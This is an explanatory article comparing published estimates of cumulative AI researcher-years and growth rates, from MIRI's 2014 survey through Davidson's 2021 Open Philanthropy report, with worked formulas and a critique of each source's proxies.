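# Published estimates of cumulative AI researcher-years compared

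## How a total of researcher-years is estimated

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in 1956, when a small group of scientists held a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. One of its aims has always been artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can, at no greater cost. Several authors have since tried to measure how much human work has gone into AI, in most cases to forecast when AGI would arrive. Their unit is the researcher-year, which is one year of full-time research by one person. Their figures are hard to compare because some counted the researchers at work in a single year, others measured how fast the field was growing, and very few added up all the work to date.

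Forecasters want the total because calendar years are a poor measure of research effort. An argument from "more than sixty years without AGI" gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Counting researcher-years weights each year by the number of people working. Sinick and a co-author, surveying the size of the field in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, held that funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years" are all more relevant to progress than calendar years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and receives only yearly bulletins on the inputs to AI research, along with the news that AGI has not yet arrived. What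 that person should believe in 2021 depends partly on how many researcher-years the bulletins add up to. niplav (2025), a pseudonymous entrant in a contest for rough quantitative estimates, wanted the total as evidence on whether there is a route to intelligence besides deep learning. If clever people have spent an enormous number of years on AI without finding one, that is some evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger the more years they spent.

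### Headcounts, totals and proxies

The headcount, r, is the number of AI researchers at work in a given year. The cumulative total, R, is the sum of all researcher-years up to a given date, or the integral of r over time. Davidson uses the same two letters. A headcount of, say, 20,000 is not enough to calculate the total, which also depends on how the field reached that size. The growth rate, g, is the yearly percentage increase in the headcount.

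A researcher-year is defined as full-time work, so a headcount must be adjusted for people who do research part-time. Official statistics distinguish the headcount of research staff from their "full-time equivalent", as does the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international handbook on research statistics. The notes to UNESCO's *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* give the standard definition of full-time equivalent as the hours a person actually spends on research in a year divided by the hours people conventionally work. Ten professors who each give 40 percent of their time to AI make a headcount of ten but only four researcher-years. Summing headcounts without this correction treats everyone as a full-time researcher and makes the total too high.

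Where nobody has counted the researchers, authors use a proxy for the headcount, such as the number of papers or conference attendance. A proxy gives the right growth rate only if its ratio to the number of researchers stays constant, and often it does not. For example, online viewing can increase conference attendance without any increase in research. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) warns that online and hybrid formats can raise participation and so make comparisons over time less straightforward.

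In data on science in general, the choice of proxy can change the estimated growth rate by a factor of two. Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* gives three worldwide series. PhDs had doubled roughly every 18 years since 1961 (3.9 percent growth a year) and patents every 19, but papers had doubled every nine years in the second half of the twentieth century (8.0 percent a year), according to the bibliometric work Gastfriend relied on. The paper series will overstate the growth in people if scientists now publish more papers each, and understate it if papers now have more authors, but paper counts alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

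### The formula for steady growth

Suppose the headcount grows at the same rate g every year. At any moment it is then rising at a yearly pace of ln(1 + g) times its own size, where ln is the natural logarithm. (The logarithm enters because growth compounds within the year. For a g of 10 percent, ln(1 + g) is 0.0953, slightly less than g itself.) Now add up both sides of that statement over the whole history of the field. The rises in the headcount add up to the final headcount minus the starting count, which is the number of researchers that the author assumes for the first year. The headcounts themselves add up to R. So

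final headcount − starting count = ln(1 + g) × R

and therefore

**R = (final headcount − starting count) / ln(1 + g)**

An imaginary field that starts with 100 researchers and grows by 10 percent a year reaches 10,000 after a little over 48 years. The total over that period is 9,900 / 0.0953, or about 104,000 researcher-years. Adding up one headcount per year gives about 99,000 with January figures and 109,000 with December figures, so the formula's result is between the two.

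Most of this total is recent. In the first half of the 48 years, the field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 and completes about 9,400 researcher-years, 9 percent of the total. The last ten years contribute about 64,000, or 62 percent. Dropping the starting count from the formula raises the total by only 1 percent, so the total is about the present headcount divided by ln(1 + g), or equivalently the present headcount times 1.44 times the doubling time in years. At 10 percent growth, the field doubles every 7.3 years, so the total equals about ten and a half years of work at the field's present size.

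The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described the same effect in science as a whole. In a passage from his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*, he wrote that a young scientist looking back at the end of a normal career would find that 80 to 90 percent of all scientific work had taken place "before his very eyes". Price had found that science doubled about every 15 years, so a 45-year career spans three doublings. Work done before the career makes up one eighth of the total at its end, and the other seven eighths, or 87.5 percent, falls within it. In the imaginary field with 10 percent growth, three doublings take only 22 years.

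### Backward and forward estimates

An author can apply the formula from either end. A backward estimate begins with a recent headcount and works back in time, shrinking the field by the growth rate each year. A forward estimate begins with a starting count and applies assumed growth rates until the present. If the author knows the growth rate exactly, both give the same total. If not, they go wrong in opposite directions and by very different amounts. Here is the imaginary field again, over the same 48 years, at three assumed growth rates:

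| Assumed growth rate | Backward estimate, from 10,000 researchers at the end | Forward estimate, from 100 researchers at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 186,000 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| 20% | 55,000 | 3,700,000 |

In a backward estimate, assuming a higher growth rate g lowers the total, because it implies that fewer people worked in the field in the past. If 10,000 people work in a field today, about 1,600 worked in it ten years ago at 20 percent annual growth, compared with about 6,100 at 5 percent. The total falls roughly in proportion to the doubling time. In a forward estimate, a higher g raises the total, and the effect is much larger because the starting count is multiplied by 1 + g for every year of the field's history. At 20 percent, the original 100 researchers become 670,000. If the true rate is 10 percent, assuming 11 percent makes a forward estimate about 42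 percent too high and a backward estimate about 8 percent too low. The starting count also matters much more in a forward estimate. Doubling it to 200 doubles the forward total but changes the backward total by only 1 percent.

Forward estimates tend to have very wide ranges. niplav worked forward from the Dartmouth workshop, using a separate range of growth rates for each era of the field, and the upper end of the resulting estimate is 36 times the lower end.

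Crude historical data distorts backward estimates much less. Gastfriend checked Price's claim by adding up PhDs, using American records from 1900 but, for most other countries, records only from 1999. Gastfriend filled the gap by drawing a straight line back to each country's first PhD. This method is rough, but those countries granted relatively few PhDs even in 1999, so a bad guess about 1950 could not change the total much. Assuming that scientists earn the degree at 27 and die at 80, Gastfriend found that 90 percent of all scientists since 1900 were still alive. However, if the recent headcount in a backward estimate is too high by half, the total is too high by half as well.

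A forward estimate has the advantage of ending in a headcount that anyone can check. If the assumptions produce 670,000 researchers in a field that visibly has 10,000, they need revising. An author can also assume a starting count, take a recent headcount from a survey and solve for the average growth rate between them, as Davidson did for some of the growth rates in an appendix. This removes the worst of the compounded error, but the total still depends on how the headcount grew between the two dates.

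When growth is uneven, the history can be divided into periods, with the formula applied to each and the results added. Suppose the imaginary field still grows from 100 researchers to 10,000 in 48 years, but at 5 percent a year in the first half and 15.2 percent in the second. The total drops from 104,000 to about 73,000. If the fast growth comes first, the total rises to about 163,000, because the field is then large for much longer. The average growth rate is the same in all three cases. Davidson notes that the more slowly a field has been growing, the more researcher-years it has accumulated relative to its present headcount, and the harder it is to raise the total by a further 1 percent. Under steady growth, the headcount r and the total R grow at the same rate, but when headcount growth suddenly speeds up, the total grows more slowly than the headcount for years.

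### Choices that every estimator makes

With any method, an author has to decide who counts as a researcher, which countries to include, how to count people who do research part-time, when the field began, and how it grew over time. Many authors make some of these choices without mentioning them, usually by adopting whatever their data source covers.

The start date is the least troublesome choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains Davidson's report in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022). The explanation describes the Dartmouth workshop as the natural start, but also accepts 1945, the year of the first digital computer, as reasonable. Extending the imaginary field back ten years, at the same 10 percent growth, raises its total by less than 1 percent.

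The total depends on who counts as a researcher. Sinick and the co-author found one professional group for AI with a little over 1,000 members and an academic search engine that listed 260,000 authors in the field, and the total scales with whichever figure is used. The definition also affects the growth rate. Sinick and the co-author quote a US National Science Foundation summary of Price's work, according to which the number of scientists doubled every 20 years by stricter measures and every ten by looser ones. By the rule of thumb above, the strict definition implies a past total of about 29 years of work by the present headcount, and the loose one about 14. A strict definition therefore lowers the total by a smaller proportion than it lowers the headcount.

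Geography can also distort both inputs. The same National Science Foundation text gives annual growth of 3.3 percent for researchers of all kinds in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 10.8 percent for those in China. In AI, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks China first in publication volume and finds that industry now produces over 90 percent of notable models. UNESCO cautions that national research surveys do not always cover the business sector, and its regional figures may include estimates from headcounts for countries that report no full-time equivalents. A count of American academics would therefore miss much of the present field and, because recent years make up so much of R, much of the total.

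Most published sources don't give a total number of researcher-years. Davidson looked for the average growth in the number of AI researchers and found no source that reported it directly. Sources instead gave the number of researchers at one moment, the growth in conference attendance, or the growth in research papers. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* is typical. It gives a yearly count (27,396 people at six large conferences in 2018) and a growth rate (21 percent a year from 2011). Estimating R usually means combining a headcount from one author with a growth rate from another, who may have counted different people.

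## 2014 to 2020: the first counts of papers, attendees and researchers

The first of these estimates is a survey for MIRI that Sinick and a co-author published in January 2014. They wanted to measure AI research in "quality-adjusted researcher years", which weight researchers' time by the quality of their work, but they gave no method for calculating the weights and no figure in that unit. They mostly measured the size of AI relative to computer science, and called their findings a "quick and dirty" starting point for others.

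### AI as a share of computer science

Sinick and the co-author measured AI's share of computer science to reduce the error from incomplete databases. A database that misses many AI papers probably misses many other computer science papers too, so dividing one count by the other cancels part of the error. If a database contains 60 percent of all AI papers and 65 percent of all computer science papers, its count of AI papers is 40 percent too low, but its estimate of AI's share is only 8 percent too low. A reader with a rough idea of the size of computer science can then estimate the size of AI.

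Most of their data came from Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine that sorted research by subject. It had separate headings for AI and three related fields: natural language and speech, machine learning and pattern recognition, and computer vision. Sinick and the co-author therefore gave most figures twice, once for the AI heading alone and once with the related fields added. The percentages are shares of computer science.

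| Measure | Computer science | AI alone | AI and related fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2005–2010 | 100% | about 10% | about 20% |
| Authors | 1.6 million | 0.26 million (16%) | 39% |
| Journals | 1,360 | 106 (8%) | 172 (13%) |
| Leading conferences | 3,519 | 361 (10%) | 561 (16%) |
| Organisations | 11,338 | 7,125 (63%) | 21,802 (192%) |

They settled on about 10 percent. The publication shares had been roughly the same in each five-year period since 1990, and some evidence from outside the search engine gave similar figures. The computational intelligence society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, had 8 percent as many members as its computer society. AI also received about 9 percent of the US National Science Foundation's computer science budget, assuming that a division with three programmes split its money equally among them.

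Their only evidence on research quality was prizes. They counted six of the 46 Turing Awards (13 percent), the highest honour in computer science, as awards for AI, although their list contains seven. Because this share is close to AI's share of publications, they suggested that research quality may be similar in AI and in computer science generally. If so, adjusting for quality would not change AI's share much. However, so few prizes over half a century are weak evidence about the work of thousands of people.

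The organisation figures put AI at an impossible 192 percent of computer science because adding the four fields together counts a university active in all of them four times. Even the 63 percent for AI alone is a poor measure of the amount of research, since a university with one AI researcher counts as much as a university with a hundred. Sinick and the co-author found the high ratio puzzling and gave it little weight. They acknowledged that the 39 percent for authors also double-counts people who publish in more than one of the fields.

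The 0.26 million AI authors may include people who wrote one paper as students and then left, or who work mainly in another field, so the figure is not a headcount of AI researchers. Sinick and the co-author considered publication counts a better guide to the amount of research. The only official headcount they cited was the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States. They did not apply their publication shares to this figure. Doing so would give about 2,700 American AI researchers by the narrow definition and 5,300 by the broad one, assuming that AI researchers publish as many papers per person as other computer scientists.

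Such a share also goes out of date. By 2018, more than 21 percent of new computer science PhDs in North America specialised in AI or machine learning, according to *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), part of Stanford University's yearly collection of data on the field. That is twice MIRI's narrow share but close to its broad one, so some of the apparent rise may come from a difference in definition.

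### The growth in papers up to 2010

In Microsoft Academic Search data, the number of AI publications grew by more than 100 percent every five years between 1965 and 1995 (more than 14.9 percent a year) and by about 50 percent every five years between 1995 and 2010 (about 8.4 percent a year). Yearly output therefore rose at least 64-fold in the first 30 years and about 3.4-fold in the next 15. Growth over the whole period averaged nearly 13 percent a year.

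Sinick and the co-author did not turn this into a growth rate for researchers, writing that they had not studied the question "in sufficient depth to make meaningful estimates". They offered the growth in scientists and engineers of all kinds as a "very weak proxy", such as the OECD's 3.3 percent a year, which is less than half the growth rate of AI papers at the time. They also pointed to research on falling productivity per scientist and on the rising number of authors per paper, either of which can make the number of papers grow more slowly than the number of researchers.

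A third growth rate, about 13 percent a year, comes from funding. The National Science Foundation budget that includes AI rose by 530 percent between 1996 and 2011. Part of that increase only offset inflation, and the budget also covered research on databases and on how people use computers. Still, a forecaster reading the post in 2014 could have defended any estimate from 3 to 13 percent a year for recent growth in the number of AI researchers.

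### Conference attendance

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used conference attendance to estimate growth of 21 percent a year from 2011 to 2018, well above any of the rates in the MIRI post. The researchers took their figures from a spreadsheet that the AI Index had compiled from conference organisers, and selected the conferences with more than 2,000 participants in 2018. They left out one large conference, the robotics meeting IROS, because it had no figure for 2018. It had 2,678 attendees in 2017, too few to change the result much. Attendance at the other six large conferences rose from about 7,300 in 2011 to 27,396 in 2018, a factor of 3.76. Six smaller conferences had 4,754 participants in total.

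The page does not name the six large conferences, but they must include the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which was the largest in the field. Perrault and colleagues reported that NeurIPS expected 13,500 people in 2019, 41 percent more than in 2018 and over 800 percent more than in 2012. That implies about 9,600 attendees in 2018, or 35 percent of the total for all six, and fewer than 1,500 in 2012. If NeurIPS also drew about 1,500 in 2011, attendance at the other five grew by about 17 percent a year, and NeurIPS adds about four percentage points to the growth rate for all six.

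AI Impacts also chose conferences by their size in the final year, which favours those that grew fastest and so pushes the rate up. A conference that grew from 500 attendees in 2011 to 5,000 in 2018 would qualify as large, while one that shrank from 3,000 to 1,500 would not.

Attendance can overcount or undercount researchers. Someone who goes to three of the six conferences is counted three times, and a researcher who attends none isn't counted. Students, recruiters and engineers who come to learn about the field count as much as full-time researchers. A fashionable field probably attracts visitors faster than it gains researchers, so 21 percent is more plausible as an upper estimate for 2011 to 2018.

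Davidson later listed the 21 percent figure among estimates of researcher growth, although AI Impacts did not convert attendance into a headcount or calculate a cumulative total on this page.

Newer figures are not fully comparable with the earlier series. The AI Index's attendance counts for thirteen conferences, published by Our World in Data, include online participants. Attendance at ICML, another machine-learning conference, jumped in 2021, probably because the organisers held it online that year.

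### The AI Index's count of papers

The yearly counts of AI papers that later forecasters used most come from the AI Index. Perrault and colleagues took them from Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of peer-reviewed literature, and included journal articles, reviews and conference papers. The count rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years, an 8.6-fold increase, or 11.3 percent a year.

The highlights at the front of the same report state that the volume of AI papers grew "by more than 300%" between 1998 and 2018. This is literally true, since AI papers rose 8.6-fold and a 300 percent increase is fourfold. But a growth rate calculated from the 300 percent figure would be only 7.2 percent a year, which is far too low. The main text explains the difference by reporting that AI's *share* of all published papers tripled, reaching 3 percent of journal publications and 9 percent of conference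 papers. For the share to triple while AI papers rose 8.6-fold, the total number of papers must have risen about 2.9-fold.

This arithmetic also divides the growth in AI papers into two roughly equal parts. One is the growth in papers of all kinds, about 5.4 percent a year, and the other is AI's rising share of them. The growth in all papers may have several causes, such as more scientists, more papers per scientist and a database that covers more journals. Of these, only more scientists would add researcher-years.

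The AI Index and MIRI series overlap, and together they imply that the number of AI papers grew faster after 2010. If it grew by 8.4 percent a year from 1998 to 2010, as in MIRI's data, it must have grown by about 16 percent a year from 2010 to 2018 to reach the AI Index's total. However, the two databases cover different publications and define AI differently, so part of this acceleration may not be real.

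The 2019 report also counted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. That count grew much faster, increasing more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2019, or about 40 percent a year. Perrault and colleagues noted that AI researchers had increasingly posted their papers on arXiv. The increase therefore reflects both growth in research and a change in where people publish it, which makes the count a poor guide to the number of researchers.

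Even the peer-reviewed series excludes company researchers who do not publish. Universities accounted for 85 percent of AI papers from the United States, 90 percent of those from Europe and 92 percent of those from China. Yet more than 60 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2018, up from 20 percent in 2004. If researchers publish less after they join a company, the paper count leaves out a growing part of the workforce, and the headcount has grown faster than 11 percent.

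*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (AI Index, 2021) found that the number of AI journal publications rose by 34.5 percent from 2019 to 2020, three times the earlier long-run rate. That figure covers only one year and leaves out conference papers, which matter more in AI than in most sciences.

### Published authors

A count of authors comes closer to a headcount. Jean-François Gagné, chief executive of the Canadian company Element AI, published one in the *Global AI Talent Report 2019*. His team covered 21 leading conferences, up from three in the previous year's report (Element AI, 2019), and found that 22,400 people had written at least one paper for them in 2018. Someone with ten papers counts only once, so the figure avoids the main form of double counting in a paper series.

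VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019) reports that the number of authors in 2018 was 19 percent higher than in 2017 and 36 percent higher than in 2015. The 36 percent rise averages 10.8 percent a year, close to the AI Index's long-run growth in papers. Growth was about 7 percent a year from 2015 to 2017 and 19 percent in 2018, so quoting only the latest year gives nearly twice the three-year average. Davidson's appendix cites the 19 percent figure but dates the 22,400 authors to 2019, although they published in 2018.

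The definition omits anyone who published only in journals or at lesser conferences, and anyone who published nothing that year. TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* notes that Gagné's report acknowledged possible gaps among think tanks, private laboratories and independent researchers. The AI Index counted 88,429 papers a year. If Gagné's 22,400 people had written them all, each would have had to produce about four without a co-author, so the AI Index must cover the work of many more people.

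The count of 22,400 makes no correction for part-time research, which biases it upward as an estimate of researcher-years. A biologist who contributed data to one paper counts as much as someone who spent the whole year on AI.

Gagné's team also searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves as AI specialists and found more than 36,000, compared with 22,000 a year earlier. This 66 percent rise is over three times the rise in authors. Some of these people had probably entered the field during the year, but others may only have changed how they described their work. *US AI Workforce*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cites the earlier figure, Element AI's 2018 estimate of roughly 22,000 PhD-educated specialists. This figure is easy to confuse with the following year's count of 22,400 authors, but the two come from different methods and describe different groups.

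Element AI's other early estimates were about 5,000 people, fewer than 10,000, and at most 90,000. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* recounts that news stories and recruiters often repeated the figure of fewer than 10,000, although the company had not made its method clear.

The next edition, *Global AI talent report 2020* (Desrosiers, 2020), added technical jobs in industry and counted authors on arXiv. It did not repeat the conference count in the same form, so its figures do not show how the group of 22,400 changed. The think tank MacroPolo continued to use conference papers, but only to study where leading researchers come from and work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) takes its sample from NeurIPS, which accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, an increase of 23 percent a year. The acceptance rate rose from 21.6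 to 25.6 percent over the same period, which implies that submissions grew by only 16 percent a year. A count of authors at selective conferences therefore depends on how many papers the organisers accept.

### Tencent's 200,000

The largest of the early headcounts comes from China. In a white paper on global AI talent, *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), Tencent Research Institute and the recruitment service BOSS Zhipin estimated that about 300,000 people worked in AI worldwide, 200,000 of them in industry and 100,000 in universities. They were concerned about a shortage of workers, and the press focused on this too. Chen, in *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, compared the 300,000 with a demand in the millions.

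The team explained only part of its university figure. It used CSRankings, an index of computer science departments, to identify 367 universities with AI research, and estimated that these had more than 6,000 academics and more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students in the field. It described the remaining 24,000 or so only as "others". Students therefore make up at least 70 percent of the university total, and many of them, particularly on master's courses, would have spent much of their time in classes.

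The white paper gives no calculation for its figure of 200,000 people in industry, but its other figures suggest one. It lists 2,617 AI start-ups worldwide. The 1,078 in the United States had about 78,700 employees and the 592 in China about 39,200, an average of 71 per company across the two countries. If the other 947 start-ups were of similar size, all 2,617 employed about 185,000 people. The white paper also estimates the size of the AI research teams at Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu, Tencent and Facebook, which add between 5,000 and 8,500 people if its ranges apply to each company. That brings the total to between 190,000 and 193,000, close to the published 200,000.

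If that is how the team reached the figure, it counts the entire staff of AI start-ups, including salespeople, managers and accountants. Many of the technical staff would have been building products, too. The white paper assigns 40 percent of the American start-up employees and 62 percent of the Chinese ones to companies that apply AI rather than make chips or develop the underlying technology. The figure also seems to omit AI researchers at banks, carmakers and other established firms, because the company data cover only start-ups and ten technology giants. The omission is probably much smaller than the overcount.

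Adding the industry and university figures also double-counts some people. Of 204 leading academics the team studied in detail, 52 also held senior positions in companies. The overlap is probably smaller among less prominent academics and students, but the white paper does not correct for it. The team acknowledged that they had worked for about two months, that none of their databases was a census, and that they had filled missing values with averages of neighbouring entries.

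Davidson nevertheless cited the 200,000 as "researchers worldwide in tech", although it is a count of industry workers. It is about nine times Gagné's 22,400. The CSET analysts attributed such gaps to the lack of any accepted definition of an "AI expert", and the white paper's categories support this explanation. Its total is just over 6,000 if only academics are counted, about 76,000 if graduate students are added, and 300,000 if everyone it includes is counted.

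## 2021: Open Philanthropy's range of growth rates

Davidson used several of these early counts in the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The report gives no estimate of the cumulative total R, because its forecast of AGI doesn't need one. In the forecasting model, every 1 percent increase in R (a "trial") has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 takes about 70 such increases, and so does going from 100,000 to 200,000. The forecast therefore depends on how fast R has grown since 1956 and how fast it will grow in future, and an estimate of R that is ten times too high at every date would not change it.

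The model raises the probability of AGI only if AI research grows faster than a typical research field, so it also needs a growth rate for such a field. Davidson mostly used 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in American research and development between 1930 and 2014. He acknowledged that small fields may grow faster than research as a whole, so he also gave results for 8.6 percent.

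The report uses the growth rate for AI again in the part on computing power, where Davidson had to decide how many doublings of computing power are equivalent to one doubling of R. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11 percent a year, R roughly doubles in seven years, so one doubling of R is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computing power. The same reasoning gives 18 at 3 percent growth and less than 3 at 21 percent.

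### The evidence in the appendix

Ideally, Davidson wrote, the figure would be the average growth in the number of AI researchers, adjusted for their quality. Since no source reported that, an appendix lists what six sources do offer:

| Evidence | Period | Growth per year, as the appendix gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences | 2011–2018 | 21% |
| Toby Ord's bounds on growth in researchers | not stated | 3% to 12% |
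| AI publications in OECD data | 1980–2019 | 9% |
| AI publications in OECD data | last ten years | 3% |
| 22,400 published researchers, from 10 in 1956 | 1956–2019 | 13% |
| 200,000 researchers in tech, from 10 in 1956 | 1956–2017 | 17% |
| Peer-reviewed papers in the AI Index | 1998–2018 | 11.4% |

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the bounds of 3 and 12 percent in an unpublished article on Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. The appendix doesn't say how Ord reached them or which years they cover. The bounds are close to the 3 to 13 percent that a reader could have taken from MIRI's data in 2014, but three other rates in the table are above Ord's upper bound.

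The six sources are not fully independent. The AI Index supplied both the attendance figures that AI Impacts used and the count of papers, which includes conference papers. The 22,400 researchers are people who published at conferences. If AI researchers started to favour conferences over journals, attendance and the number of conference authors would both rise, even if nobody new had entered the field.

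### Ten researchers in 1956

Two of the rates come from headcounts. To get a growth rate from a single headcount, Davidson assumed that ten people were working on AI in 1956. He does not explain the number in the appendix, but it may come from the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which asked for a two-month study by ten people. Ten people working for two months contribute less than two researcher-years, but some of them also worked on AI for the rest of the year, as did a few people who weren't invited.

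The calculation finds the constant annual growth rate that would turn ten researchers in 1956 into the recent headcount. For the 22,400 authors, growth over 63 years gives 13.0 percent a year. Using the correct year for that count, 2018, raises the rate only to 13.2 percent. For the 200,000 people in Tencent's study, growth over 61 years gives 17.6 percent, which should round to 18. At 17 percent a year, ten researchers in 1956 would have become only 144,000 by 2017. A period of 63 years gives 17.0 percent, so Davidson may have used the same period for both headcounts.

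The assumed starting count has more effect than either slip. These are the growth rates for other starting counts, with the corrected dates:

| Researchers in 1956 | 22,400 in 2018 | 200,000 in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| 50 | 10.3% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 13.3% |

Raising the starting count from 10 to 100 lowers the growth rate by about four percentage points. Using the smaller recent headcount, which is a ninth of the larger one, lowers it by about the same amount. Because growth compounds over six decades, errors in the starting or recent count have fairly little effect on the rate, so a headcount that is far too crude for estimating R can still give a usable average for g.

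Both calculations also mix definitions. The ten people of 1956 were scientists who had taken up a new subject, whereas the 200,000 are people in industry, many of whom did no research. Part of the 17.6 percent therefore comes from the broader definition rather than growth, so it is more of an upper limit than an estimate. The 22,400 authors have the same problem to a lesser degree.

An average growth rate since 1956 also doesn't show when the growth happened. A field that grew by 20 percent a year until 1985 and by 7.6 percent a year afterwards would have gone from the same 10 researchers to the same 22,400 by 2018. In that case, a forecaster who applied the 13 percent average to the 2020s would be assuming nearly twice the recent rate.

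### Attendance and publications in the 2010s

The highest and lowest rates, 21 percent for conference attendance and 3 percent for OECD publications, cover nearly the same decade. At 21 percent a year, attendance almost quadrupled between 2011 and 2018, while at 3 percent, publications would have risen by only 23 percent. If both figures are right, the number of conference attendees per paper tripled in those seven years.

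Some of that is believable. The AI Index (2018) says its activity measures, which include conference attendance, capture "engagement in AI activities" by academics, companies, entrepreneurs and the general public. This group is much wider than researchers and probably grew faster during the boom. NeurIPS's exceptional growth is also part of the explanation, but other large meetings were growing quickly by the end of the decade too. AAAI and CVPR, two long-established conferences, grew by around 30 percent a year, according to ICT.Moscow's summary of the 2019 AI Index report.

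The OECD figure is harder to explain because it also conflicts with other counts of papers. The OECD data show growth of 9 percent a year from 1980 to 2019 but only 3 percent a year in the last ten years, which implies about 11 percent a year before that. Up to about 2009, the OECD data give much the same rate as the AI Index, but the two then diverge. If the OECD's earlier growth was steady, its count of AI papers rose only about fourfold between 1998 and 2018, compared with 8.6-fold in the AI Index. MIRI's and the AI Index's figures together suggest that growth sped up after 2010, to around 16 percent a year, whereas the OECD data show a sharp slowdown.

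One possible reason is that the data for the latest years were incomplete. Davidson's source was an OECD web page of live data from partner organisations, and databases take time to add recent papers. If the database held only 70 percent of the papers it would eventually contain for 2019, true growth of 6.7 percent a year over the decade would look like 3 percent. Another possible reason is that the count used a broad definition of AI. Machine learning could have grown quickly while older parts of the field stagnated, and a count that covers all of them would grow slowly. The two rates in the appendix aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

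The number of conference authors, which grew 10.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, comes closest to a count of researchers. That rate lies between the two extremes, both of which are poor estimates of growth in researchers. Attendance includes too many people who do no research, and the OECD figure would mean that AI grew more slowly in the 2010s than American research and development had over the previous 80 years. Davidson included results for 3 and 21 percent in a table, but used 7 percent for the low estimate, 11 percent for the central one and 16 percent for the high one. The report's conclusion gives 16 percent as the high value, but an appendix listing the inputs to the final calculation has 11 percent for the high estimate based on researcher-years.

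### The choice of 11 percent

Davidson calls the AI Index's count of peer-reviewed papers the "preferred source" without arguing for it, but the count has clear advantages. It covers twenty years, compared with seven for attendance, and has actual counts at both ends, so it needs no guess about 1956. It excludes recruiters and other conference visitors. Peer review also sets a minimum standard, which is a small step towards the quality adjustment Davidson wanted. Its growth rate of 11 percent is near the middle of the range, so a reader who distrusted all the sources equally might have chosen something similar.

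Davidson calculated the rate from the numbers of papers in the first and last years. The exact result is 11.3 percent, not 11.4, but both round to 11 percent. This method also avoided the headline figure of "more than 300%", which Tech Brew (2019) repeated and which gives much too low a rate.

Counting papers instead of researchers assumes that the number of papers per researcher stayed the same. If each researcher signs four papers a year and each paper has four authors, the field produces one paper per researcher a year, so increases in papers signed and team size can partly cancel out.

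If papers per researcher doubled between 1998 and 2018, the number of researchers grew by 7.5 percent a year; if papers per researcher halved, it grew by 15.3 percent. Davidson's low and high values of 7 and 16 percent cover a slightly wider range, which allows for papers per researcher to have risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.2 over the twenty years.

Data on science in general suggest a smaller error. The AI Index's figures imply that papers in all subjects increased by 5.4 percent a year over the same period, while Gastfriend's data show long-run growth of 3.9 percent a year in PhDs. If both are right, papers per scientist rose by about a third in twenty years. Applying the same correction to AI lowers the estimated growth in researchers from 11.3 to 9.8 percent a year. However, AI may differ from other sciences, and its researchers have been moving into companies, where many don't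 publish, which would raise the true rate.

Any inflation in the number of papers also affects the comparison with a typical field. Davidson compared growth in AI *papers*, at 11 percent, with growth in American *researchers*, at 4.3 percent. Allowing for compounding, the first is about 2.5 times as fast. Comparing AI papers with papers of all kinds gives 11.3 against 5.4 percent, or about twice as fast. Davidson could have made this second comparison using a figure in the appendix, which lists the tripling of AI's share of all papers as growth of 5.7 percent a year, but did not use it in the forecast.

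The model applies the 11 percent growth rate from 1956 to 2036, a much longer period than the twenty years in which the AI Index counted papers. The rate may be too low for the earlier decades. In the data that MIRI used, the number of AI publications grew at least 64-fold between 1965 and 1995, but growth of 11 percent a year would give only a 23-fold increase. The rate is certainly too high for the more distant future. Davidson calculated that 22,000 researchers growing at 12.9 percent a year would become 360 million by 2100, about 5 percent of the present world population. Starting from Tencent's 200,000 would give more than three billion. Davidson therefore lowers the growth rate to 4.3 percent after 2036, and notes that his reasoning about a limit ignores any increase in the effective number of researchers from AI systems doing research.

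### Research before Dartmouth

A model based on percentage increases doesn't work if nobody did any AI research before 1956, because R would start at zero and the first day of work would be an infinitely large percentage increase. Davidson avoids this by assuming, as economists often do when modeling growth, that the field had reached a steady state by 1956. In a steady state, the headcount r and the total R grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. This assumption implies that some research took place before 1956.

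The report calls the amount of research done before the 1956 workshop "small" but does not calculate it. If steady growth at the same rate extends back indefinitely, there is no starting count to subtract, so R = r / ln(1 + g). With ten researchers in 1956 and the central growth rate of 11 percent, this gives 96 researcher-years before the workshop, or nearly ten years of work at the field's 1956 size. Growth of 3 percent gives 338 researcher-years, and 21 percent gives 52.

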